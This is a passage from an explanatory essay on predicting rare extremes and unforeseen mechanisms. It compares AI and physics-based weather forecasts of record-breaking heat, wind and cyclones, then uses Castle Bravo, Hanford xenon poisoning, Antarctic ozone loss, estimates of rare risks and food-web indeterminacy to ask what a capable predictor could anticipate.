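What a model learns about rainfall in one place may similarly help it predict rainfall in another. Some of the same researchers studied the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast predicted this rain well, possibly because it had learned from similar extremes in other regions.

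Many researchers hope that building physical laws into learned models would help them go beyond their data. Sun and colleagues checked one such law, the gradient-wind balance, which approximately holds in a cyclone above the lowest layer of air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure, where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure and $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre. On the right, $V$ is the wind speed and $f$ represents the Earth's rotation. The Category 5 cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 km of the centre. The fully trained version's forecasts also failed to satisfy it, yet they predicted the strong storms fairly well, so the lack of balance probably isn't the main reason the other version failed.

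The experiment covers one model and one kind of storm. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a similar test in which a rainfall generator called StormGen did better. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data, and it still produced storms more extreme than any that remained. But they gave it the first rainfall of each missing storm and set it to generate an extreme one. This shows that a learned model can produce storms beyond its data when it is set to do so, but a forecaster would also have to know when to use that setting.

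### The records of 2018 and 2020

Removing data is artificial, so Zhang and colleagues studied records that occurred naturally. They compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, because a single heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring grid cells.

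Across all of 2020, the learned models mostly beat HRES. On record-breaking events alone, however, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, and by the widest margin in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling. HRES had much less of this problem. Results for 2018 were similar.

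Zhang and colleagues think this is because learned models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations allow HRES to go beyond them. They also found that the learned models tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because the models were trained on the same data.

The three models each give a single forecast, but newer ones produce an ensemble. In the preprint of the same study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) expected the newer models to have similar trouble with records.

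### How a perfect forecast can miss every record

Models like GraphCast are trained to minimize squared error, which they do best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose the evidence leaves five temperatures equally likely two days ahead: 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C. The local record is 41 °C. A model that forecasts the average perfectly would predict 40 °C on each of 100 such days, so it would never forecast a temperature above the record, although about 40 of those days would exceed it.

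| Days included | Number of days | Average temperature | Average error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 100 | 40 °C | None |
| Record broken | 40 | 43 °C | 3 °C too low |
| Record broken by more than 2 °C | 20 | 44 °C | 4 °C too low |

The forecast never predicts a record, although 40 of the 100 days break it, and the forecast falls further short on days that break the record by more. This shortfall comes from picking out the hot days afterwards, not from a mistake by the forecaster. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens to any ideal forecast of the average when the outcome could fall on either side of the record. The paper concludes that growing errors on bigger records don't by themselves show that a model can't extrapolate.

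This explains well why the learned models forecast too few records and why their errors grew, but not why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model. If it picked one of the five temperatures at random, it would forecast a record on about 40 of the 100 days, which is the right number, but often on the wrong days. On the days that did break the record, its forecasts would still average 40 °C, which is 3 °C too low. To do better, HRES needs either better information about those days or an advantage in the scoring.

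There is evidence of an advantage in the scoring. Researchers commonly score learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, which is the estimate of the current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the models again for 2020, on a coarser grid, and scored all of them against each reference in turn. These are the typical errors two days ahead, on the records that ERA5 identifies:

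| Type of record | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES analysis | GraphCast, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (metres per second) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model wins against the reference that is closer to its own data. For wind, HRES wins against both.

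Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections. They also scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES was still more accurate. It was also more accurate when they selected days on which the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected days on which both HRES and a learned model forecast a heat record, which of the two was more accurate again depended on the reference used for scoring. The wind result looks more robust than the temperature result.

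### Scoring probabilities instead of averages

Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem with averages. It requires a proper score, which is one that forecasters can expect to do best on by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the example above, the true chance of a record is 40%, and a forecaster who states this can expect a score of

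$$0.4 \times (1-0.4)^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.24$$

A forecaster who always rules out a record would average 0.40, and one who always announces a record would average 0.60.

The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes past the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore also used a score for the tail of the forecast, the part beyond the record $u$:

$$S = \int_u^{\infty} \big[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big]^2\,dz$$

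Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and $x$ is the observed temperature. The second term is 1 if $x$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the forecast that lists all five temperatures averages 0.56 on this score, while the forecast of exactly 40 °C averages 0.80. Both scores cover every day, so they penalise false alarms as well as missed records.

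*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used scores of this kind on forecasts for 2022. It compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble over land, up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, the Brier score for heat records was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen than for the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, during the European heatwave, London's temperature was above every physics-based member even in the forecast from 12 hours before, but the learned ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

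Much of the gap in missed records comes from faults in the physics-based ensemble that are easy to correct. Its members are too similar, and the real temperature is more often above all of them than below all of them. After Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the ensemble missed only 9–16% of the records, about as few as WeatherNext 2. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score for forecasts three days ahead was only 14% better than before the correction. The learned ensembles therefore kept a lead, though a smaller one than the uncorrected count of missed records suggests.

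Establishing which heat records were broken is also surprisingly hard. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and the HRES analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The two learned ensembles, which had further training on the HRES analysis, are clearly more accurate than the physics-based ensemble when scored against that analysis, but the results against ERA5 are mixed. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was ahead on these as well, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the forecasts are for grid cells and a single thermometer can be hotter than its surroundings.

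### Far beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at records broken by a wide margin. They measured each margin in units of the normal year-to-year variation in the most extreme value for that place and month. They compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one, using ERA5 as the main reference. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' tail scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better at a threshold two units above it. If the learned models had a soft ceiling, their advantage should have shrunk above the old record.

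WeatherNext 2's tail score was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat this extreme, but the result calls for caution. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The ensemble was also easy to beat because it forecast such heat about eight times too often. WeatherNext 2 scored better because it gave less probability to extreme heat that never came. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but on the 28 cases that did occur, its forecasts as a whole were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

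The evidence on cold is more encouraging. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on cases where the cold went two units beyond the record, and WeatherNext 2's tail score was roughly half that of the physics-based ensemble. For three of the four, however, this advantage shrank as the cold went further beyond the record.

For wind, WeatherNext 2 and another learned ensemble, U-Cast, beat the physics-based ensemble at every depth two days in advance, but at ten days they were about 5% worse for the deepest records. A small model called GenCast-mini was worse throughout. Of the four learned models, only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every depth and lead time. These results cover one year on a coarse grid, which smooths out gusts and local peaks.

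### Better cyclone tracks, weaker winds

Newer learned models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave more probability to the storm's actual positions than the European physics-based ensemble did. They acknowledge that on another benchmark, TCBench, a different physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the learned ensembles did, though that comparison used other models and seasons.

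A strong storm can still follow an ordinary path. Sun and colleagues point out that a cyclone's track depends largely on large-scale winds that are not rare, which would explain why FourCastNet could forecast the paths of storms whose strength it got badly wrong. When the path itself is rare, learned models may forecast it less accurately than physics-based models do. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

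FGN and GenCast, the other learned ensemble in the 2025 test, both predicted peak winds that were too weak. This may have more to do with the training data than with extrapolation. ERA5, which both models were trained on, averages winds over grid cells and underestimates the strongest ones. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) concludes that models trained to reproduce ERA5 can't directly predict intensities that match observations. FGN and GenCast were trained further on the HRES analysis, which has stronger winds, but their storms stayed closer to those in ERA5.

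The weak storms did have a physically plausible relation between wind and pressure. In the HRES analysis, stronger winds go with lower pressure (rank correlation −0.88), and Chalumeau and colleagues found almost the same relation in FGN (−0.83) and GenCast (−0.84). This is a looser test than the gradient-wind balance that FourCastNet failed, because it only requires winds to be stronger when pressure is lower.

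*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than data-driven ones. The paper describes the evidence as narrow, and its formal review excluded preprints. Some of the largest and most consistent gains came from hybrid systems, which correct physics-based forecasts with machine learning or couple the two kinds of model.

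### New values and new causes

When London broke its heat record, the air followed the same physical laws as on any other day, and the training data for a global model already included air that hot from many other places. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere in a model's training data, and that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. One model in the review by Messori and colleagues could forecast cold spells across Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, but it was less accurate when the wind pattern behind the cold had few precedents in its training data.

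The refrigeration gas is a harder problem because it is a new cause. Beucler and colleagues also separate the challenge of predicting rare weather from that of predicting the climate's response to influences missing from a learned model's data. Good forecasts of familiar weather are weak evidence that a model can predict that response, since models can make them without learning the real rules, as their failure to reproduce the butterfly effect shows.

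A simple case shows how a rule can fit all the data and still fail. Suppose that soil microbes break down the compound that forms from the gas. In every measurement so far, they have removed it at a rate proportional to its concentration $c$, so a learned model fits the first of these rules. But enzymes can only work so fast, and the true rule is the second:

$$\text{rate} = kc \qquad\qquad \text{rate} = \frac{kc}{1 + c/K}$$

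Here $k$ is a constant, and $K$ is the concentration at which the microbes work at half their top speed. If all the measurements come from concentrations below a hundredth of $K$, the two rules never differ by more than 1% over that range, which few field measurements could detect. At ten times $K$, the learned rule predicts eleven times as much removal as actually occurs. The compound would build up while the model predicted that its concentration was falling. More measurements at low concentrations might only make the wrong rule look better established.

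A biochemist would expect the limit, because enzymes generally have one. A superhuman predictor that had learned about enzymes from thousands of other chemicals could predict it too, just as FourCastNet forecast storms in one ocean after learning from storms in another. A physics-based model has no automatic advantage here, because somebody would have to write the limit into it.

As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest training learned models on physics-based simulations of weather more extreme than any on record. This could prepare a model for an atmosphere much hotter than today's, but not for the gas reacting on dust.

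## Whether a physical mechanism missing from every model can be anticipated

The reaction on dust is invented, but physicists and chemists have had several large surprises like it. For each, we can ask whether a better reasoner could have found the mechanism in existing data or whether finding it required a new measurement.

### Lithium-7 and the Castle Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two to three times the forecast.

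The usual explanation is a missing reaction. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers supposedly counted on this but overlooked lithium-7, which fast neutrons can also split:

$$^7\text{Li} + n \;\to\; {}^4\text{He} + {}^3\text{H} + n$$

Here $^3\text{H}$ is tritium. A neutron comes out as well, and can make more tritium from lithium-6.

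Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. In calculations with modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where both work and where the bomb was designed, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the mistake lay elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood. They publish no figures from these calculations, so outsiders can't check them. Still, agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than the recollections that support the older explanation.

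The reaction was real, though, and physicists had barely studied it. They express the chance of a nuclear reaction as a cross-section, the target area a nucleus presents to an incoming particle, measured in barns. A paper published on the day of the test put one part of the lithium-7 reaction at 0.05 barns. By July, another Los Alamos physicist had reanalysed mostly existing measurements and estimated the whole reaction at 0.325 barns, close to the modern value of 0.302. Bates and Chadwick add that scientists should have expected the reaction from what they knew about lithium-7 by 1954.

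A better reasoner could therefore have found this mechanism without a new experiment. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, finding it would have improved the forecast very little. Nobody has identified the error that did matter, so we don't know whether a better reasoner would have found it.

The designers had allowed for errors they couldn't identify. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the task force's scientists asked for a maximum possible yield, and the designers gave a figure of about 15 megatons. The task force based its safety rules for people on that maximum and its rules for equipment on the most likely yield. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher limit to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

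The worst harm came from fallout, which overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. On Kunkle and Ristvet's account, the unexpected physics didn't cause this. They argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the forecast yield, since the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on the yield. A 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud of similar size.

### Xenon in the Hanford B reactor

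The B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was built to make plutonium for the first atomic bombs. Its chain reaction started on 26 September 1944, according to ASCE's *Hanford B Reactor*, but stopped within hours and then restarted by itself.

Splitting uranium atoms leaves fragments, and some of these absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The physicist John Wheeler had worried about this beforehand. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a chemist at DuPont, which built the reactor, recalled Wheeler's calculation that a fragment would cause trouble if its neutron-absorption cross-section exceeded about 150,000 barns. The largest measured for any atom was about 50,000. Babcock recalled that xenon-135's turned out to be about 3.5 million barns. Modern tables give about 2.6 million for slow neutrons, still about fifty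 times the old record.

Wheeler solved the puzzle quickly. He explained in *John Wheeler’s Interview (1986)*, from the same museum, that his clue was the reactor regaining its activity, which meant that the poison disappeared when the reactor was off. In a recording by Web of Stories, he said he worked out from the timing that one nucleus had to decay into another, and found a matching pair on a wall chart. Iodine-135, with a half-life of 6.6 hours, decays into xenon-135, which has a half-life of about nine hours.

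No amount of reasoning would have given the cross-section, because physicists could not calculate such a value for a particular nucleus, and they still rely on measurement. Nor would earlier reactors have shown the effect clearly. In a steadily running reactor, the share of neutrons lost to xenon is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma\phi}{\lambda + \sigma\phi}$$

where $\sigma$ is the cross-section, $\phi$ is the flow of neutrons, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which xenon decays. In a weak reactor, $\phi$ is small and most of the xenon decays before it absorbs anything. With modern values, the loss reaches half its maximum at about 8 trillion neutrons per square centimetre per second. At a hundredth of that flow, it is only about 1% of the maximum.

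A sensitive enough measurement might still have given a warning. Babcock and Wheeler visited a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to look for a growing poison, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to detect one. Babcock decided not to press them, and more than forty years later he still didn't know whether he had been right.

Wheeler had considered the mechanism of xenon poisoning, so it was not an unknown unknown. He lacked one number, which was far outside everyone's experience. An engineer or physicist who recalled the project for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History said poisoning was theoretically possible but the designers didn't think it would happen.

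The reactor survived because DuPont had given it 2,004 fuel tubes instead of the planned 1,500. Babcock recalled that he and Wheeler pressed for the change just before the shielding blocks left the factory, and that it delayed the work by about a week. He justified it to the manufacturing managers mostly by citing small losses of neutrons to extra aluminium and instrument holes. The museum credits the change to George Graves of DuPont, whom Wheeler had urged to act, while Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, credits his colleague Hood Worthington. Babcock thought that without the added fuel the reactor would probably have made at most 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the intended 250.

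### The ozone loss that the theory missed

CFCs are the closest historical parallel to the refrigeration gas. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor very toxic. In 1973, James Lovelock, who had detected them in air across the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed why they did. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing destroys them near the ground. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which then destroy ozone:

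$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \to \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$
$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \to \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The cycle leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so the atom can repeat it many thousands of times. Molina and Rowland worked this out mainly from known chemistry, before anyone had observed ozone loss. Their prediction is some of the best evidence that a capable reasoner can foresee a large side effect, and it supports the argument from competence.

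It is also evidence against that argument, because the theory was badly wrong about where and how fast the damage would occur. Models based on it predicted the largest losses about 40 km up, and by the early 1980s they predicted that the world would eventually lose only a few percent of its ozone. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third, from roughly 300 to 200 Dobson units. Most of the loss was below 25 km, where single oxygen atoms are too scarce for the second reaction to happen often.

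The models lacked the chemistry that happens on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which barely react with each other in open air. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, however, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and on their particles the two compounds react quickly:

$$\text{HCl} + \text{ClONO}_2 \to \text{Cl}_2 + \text{HNO}_3$$

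When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms. The atoms destroy ozone through another cycle, which combines two ClO molecules and doesn't need single oxygen atoms. Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed the cloud reaction in 1986.

A better reasoner could probably have proposed this reaction earlier, since satellites had been observing the clouds since the late 1970s, chemists knew both compounds, and some had noticed the reaction on the walls of laboratory vessels. A superhuman predictor that systematically listed possible reactions on surfaces might well have included this one. But with 100 trace gases and 10 kinds of surface, the list would have had 49,500 combinations of two gases and a surface, nearly all of them unimportant.

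Identifying the dangerous reaction took new measurements. Chemists established in 1987 that it is fast on ice. Until then, other explanations for the ozone hole were also plausible, such as winds lifting ozone-poor air from below. Aircraft that flew into the hole that year found that chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose steeply where ozone fell, which settled most of the argument. By then, governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs.

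Expectations also delayed the discovery. A NASA satellite had recorded the low ozone values, but its software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors, and the scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. A predictor that relies too heavily on its model can similarly misread data that would correct the model.

The same would probably be true of the refrigeration gas. Even a predictor that had listed the reaction on dust would find it hard to know, without an experiment, that this was the reaction to worry about.

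### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists considered a mechanism far more dangerous than any of these and correctly ruled it out. Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

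Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report that Los Alamos National Laboratory later released. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation. They knew how quickly hot electrons radiate energy, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. They therefore exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react at every collision, with a cross-section of 2 barns. The measured cross-sections for reactions between nitrogen and neutrons reached only about an eighth of a barn.

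Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin, a factor of about 1.6 in the passage quoted by Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, was smaller than the error in the Bravo forecast. But that margin applied at temperatures around 100 billion degrees. Reaching them would have taken bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the abstract reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and in such a large volume of hot air another effect would remove even more energy.

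This method worked because even a worst-case assumption about the missing number gave a safe answer. It would not have worked at Hanford, where designers who assumed the worst about every unmeasured fragment would have concluded that the reactor could never run. The quantum-mechanical limit on a nucleus's cross-section for absorbing slow neutrons is about 26 million barns, more than 170 times the level that worried Wheeler.

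Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also acknowledged a distant possibility that their argument didn't cover, which was that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument about its risk is sound. Then

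$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A risk assessment supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose a predictor calculates a one in a billion chance that the gas will ruin the world's soils. Suppose also that such arguments have a serious flaw one time in a thousand, and that the risk is 1% if this one does. The total is

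$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-5}$$

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change it.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. They also separate the ways in which an argument can fail:

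$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Here $T$ means that the underlying theory is adequate, $M$ that the model built from it is adequate, and $C$ that the calculations are correct. If $T$ and $C$ each have a 99.9% chance of holding and $M$ has a 98% chance, the chance of a flaw is about 2.2%. In the ozone forecasts, $M$ failed because the models left out the clouds, although the general laws of chemistry were sound. A superhuman predictor would make far fewer calculation errors, but even perfect calculation would not correct a model that is missing a reaction.

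One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that this holds for ordinary risks, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. The formula therefore matters most for tiny risks of enormous harm. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below $10^{-40}$. Hardly any human argument is reliable enough to support an estimate that low.

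The formula shows how an estimate can be misleading, but it doesn't give a value for $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, and the 1% in the example is a guess. The true value could be much lower, because most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean that the feared disaster will happen. If a flawed argument carried a risk of only one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, close to the original estimate.

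Independent arguments that a catastrophe will not happen give more assurance together than one alone, because all of them would have to be flawed for it to occur. If two independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Bethe gave a second argument that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. He reasoned that the material around a bomb stays much cooler than the centre of a star, so nuclear reactions there must be rarer than in stars, which burn slowly. His argument relied on evidence from astronomy instead of an assumed value for nitrogen, but it shared much of its nuclear physics with the first argument, so their errors were not fully independent.

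### Failures that have happened only once

Records of past surprises offer another way to estimate the chance of something unconsidered. During the war, the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed what is now called the Good–Turing estimate. If an observer has recorded $n$ events, and $n_1$ types of event appear exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

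Suppose an operator of refrigeration plants has recorded 1,000 failures, and 12 types of failure occurred only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

To see why, pick one of the 1,000 failures at random and pretend that it was the last to happen. It would have been new to the operator exactly when no other failure on the list shares its type, which is true of 12 of them. The same reasoning can be written as an average. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

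$$\frac{E[n_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected probability that the $n$th failure is of a type missing from the first $n-1$. The estimate is rough, and with only 12 types seen only once, it could easily be wrong by half. But it doesn't require a list of possible failures, so it can be used to estimate the probability of the catch-all, "something not on the list".

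It assumes, however, that the next failure comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which isn't true when the technology is new. The plants' record contains no information about failures of a gas they have never used. A smooth record can be even more misleading, because an operator with no one-off failures would get an estimate of zero. The smaller reactors that preceded Hanford's had run without visible trouble from xenon, so counting their failures would not have indicated what a far more powerful reactor would do.

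The estimate also counts only failures that somebody has noticed and classified. Ozone loss over Antarctica had already begun by 1980, but it would not have been on anyone's list. The estimate also gives every new type of failure equal weight, whether it involves a leaking valve or the loss of soil bacteria across a continent.

A predictor could estimate the probability that a new chemical will do harm in some unforeseen way from a broad record, such as how often the industrial chemicals of the past century did so. That would be better than guessing. But few chemicals have been as long-lived and as widely released as CFCs, so only a handful of cases would be relevant to a gas of that kind.

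## Whether the side effects of intervening in an ecosystem can be predicted

Few chemicals resemble CFCs, but people have deliberately released or removed thousands of species, so ecosystems provide a much longer record of interventions and their side effects. The difficulty is also different, because planners often know which species eat which but still have to work out what happens once a change to one species has affected all the others.

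### Cats, rats and seabirds

Suppose an island has cats, rats and seabirds. The cats eat the rats and the seabirds, and the rats eat the seabirds' eggs and chicks. Removing the cats would spare the seabirds they now eat, but it would also let the rats multiply.

Ecologists describe such a system with a community matrix, $A$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the effect of a small increase in species $j$ on the growth of species $i$. With seabirds first, rats second and cats third, the matrix might be

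$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -0.5 & -0.3 \\ 0 & -1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The $-1$s mean that each species limits its own growth, for example through competition for nest sites. The zeros mean that rats and cats have plenty of other food, so their numbers don't depend on their prey here.

Now suppose that people push on the system steadily, for instance by trapping cats every year. If $u$ is the push on each species and $x$ is the resulting change in their numbers, the numbers settle when

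$$Ax + u = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = -A^{-1}u$$

For the island,

$$-A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.05 \\ 0 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column gives the lasting result of adding one unit of cats. Removing one unit reverses the signs, so rats rise by 0.5 and seabirds by 0.05.

The inverse works because it adds up every route by which the change can travel. If $B$ contains only the effects between different species, then $A = B - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and

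$$-A^{-1} = I + B + B^2 + B^3 + \dots$$

as long as the effects are weak enough for the sum to converge. $B$ contains the direct effects, $B^2$ the routes through one other species, and so on. With fewer cats, seabirds gain 0.3 directly. They lose $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the additional rats, which leaves 0.05.

If the rats' effect on seabirds is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the result is $0.3 - 0.35 = -0.05$, and removing cats harms the birds. The sign changes at 0.6. If field studies can only place the rats' effect between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely, the plan has a one in four chance of harming the birds. The managers can't be sure of the outcome, even though they have accounted for every species and link, because two large effects nearly cancel.

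### How often the direction is in doubt

A change in one species can reach another by many more routes in a larger food web. If each of ten species affected all the others, there would be 109,601 routes from one species to another that didn't pass through any species twice. Real webs have far fewer links, but the number of routes still grows quickly with their size.

In 1988, the ecologist Peter Yodzis assigned plausible interaction strengths at random in models of real food webs and found that the direction of many long-term responses depended on the draw. These model ecosystems settle into a steady balance, so the unpredictability doesn't require chaos. Iles and Novak (2016) report in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs* that predictions of direction in Yodzis's analysis and similar ones could fall to 50% accuracy, the same as a coin flip. Novak,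 Wootton and colleagues (2011) found in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* that about 25 pairwise interactions are enough to make predictions of direction unreliable unless the strengths are known very accurately. Even poor estimates of strength gave better predictions, on average, than knowing only whether each effect was positive or negative.

*Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (Koslicki and Novak, 2017) gives an example with only four species. Species 2 eats species 1, species 3 eats species 2, and species 4 eats both 2 and 3. In the correct matrix of interaction strengths, species 4's benefit from species 2 is 0.045. If an ecologist estimates it at 0.005, two of the 16 predicted responses have the wrong sign. For example, a sustained boost to species 1's growth should lower its own population by about 12 units,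 but the predicted response is a rise of 0.7. The error of 0.04 is small compared with the strongest effects in the matrix, which have a size of 1, but it is almost 90% of the correct value. If species 4 ate only species 3, the web would be a simple chain, and errors in the interaction strengths could not change the sign of any response.

Real food webs may be easier to predict, because body size strongly influences how much an animal eats and how fast it grows, so interaction strengths aren't arbitrary. *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs*, by Berlow, Dunne and colleagues, used model webs built on this principle and found that simple functions of easily observed quantities predicted well how losing one species would affect another. Iles and Novak found that body-size rules make most interactions weak and a few very strong. An indirect effect is strong only if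 every link along its route is strong, so most long routes have little effect. Accurately measuring just the strongest 5% of interactions improved predictions considerably, even when estimates of the others were wrong by up to a factor of ten.

Iles and Novak acknowledge that large webs with relatively few links are an important exception, since predictions for them were still only slightly better than a coin flip. Large real webs seem to have relatively few links, though ecologists may have missed many weak ones. The species that matter most may also break the body-size rules, as sea otters do with their unusually fast metabolism.

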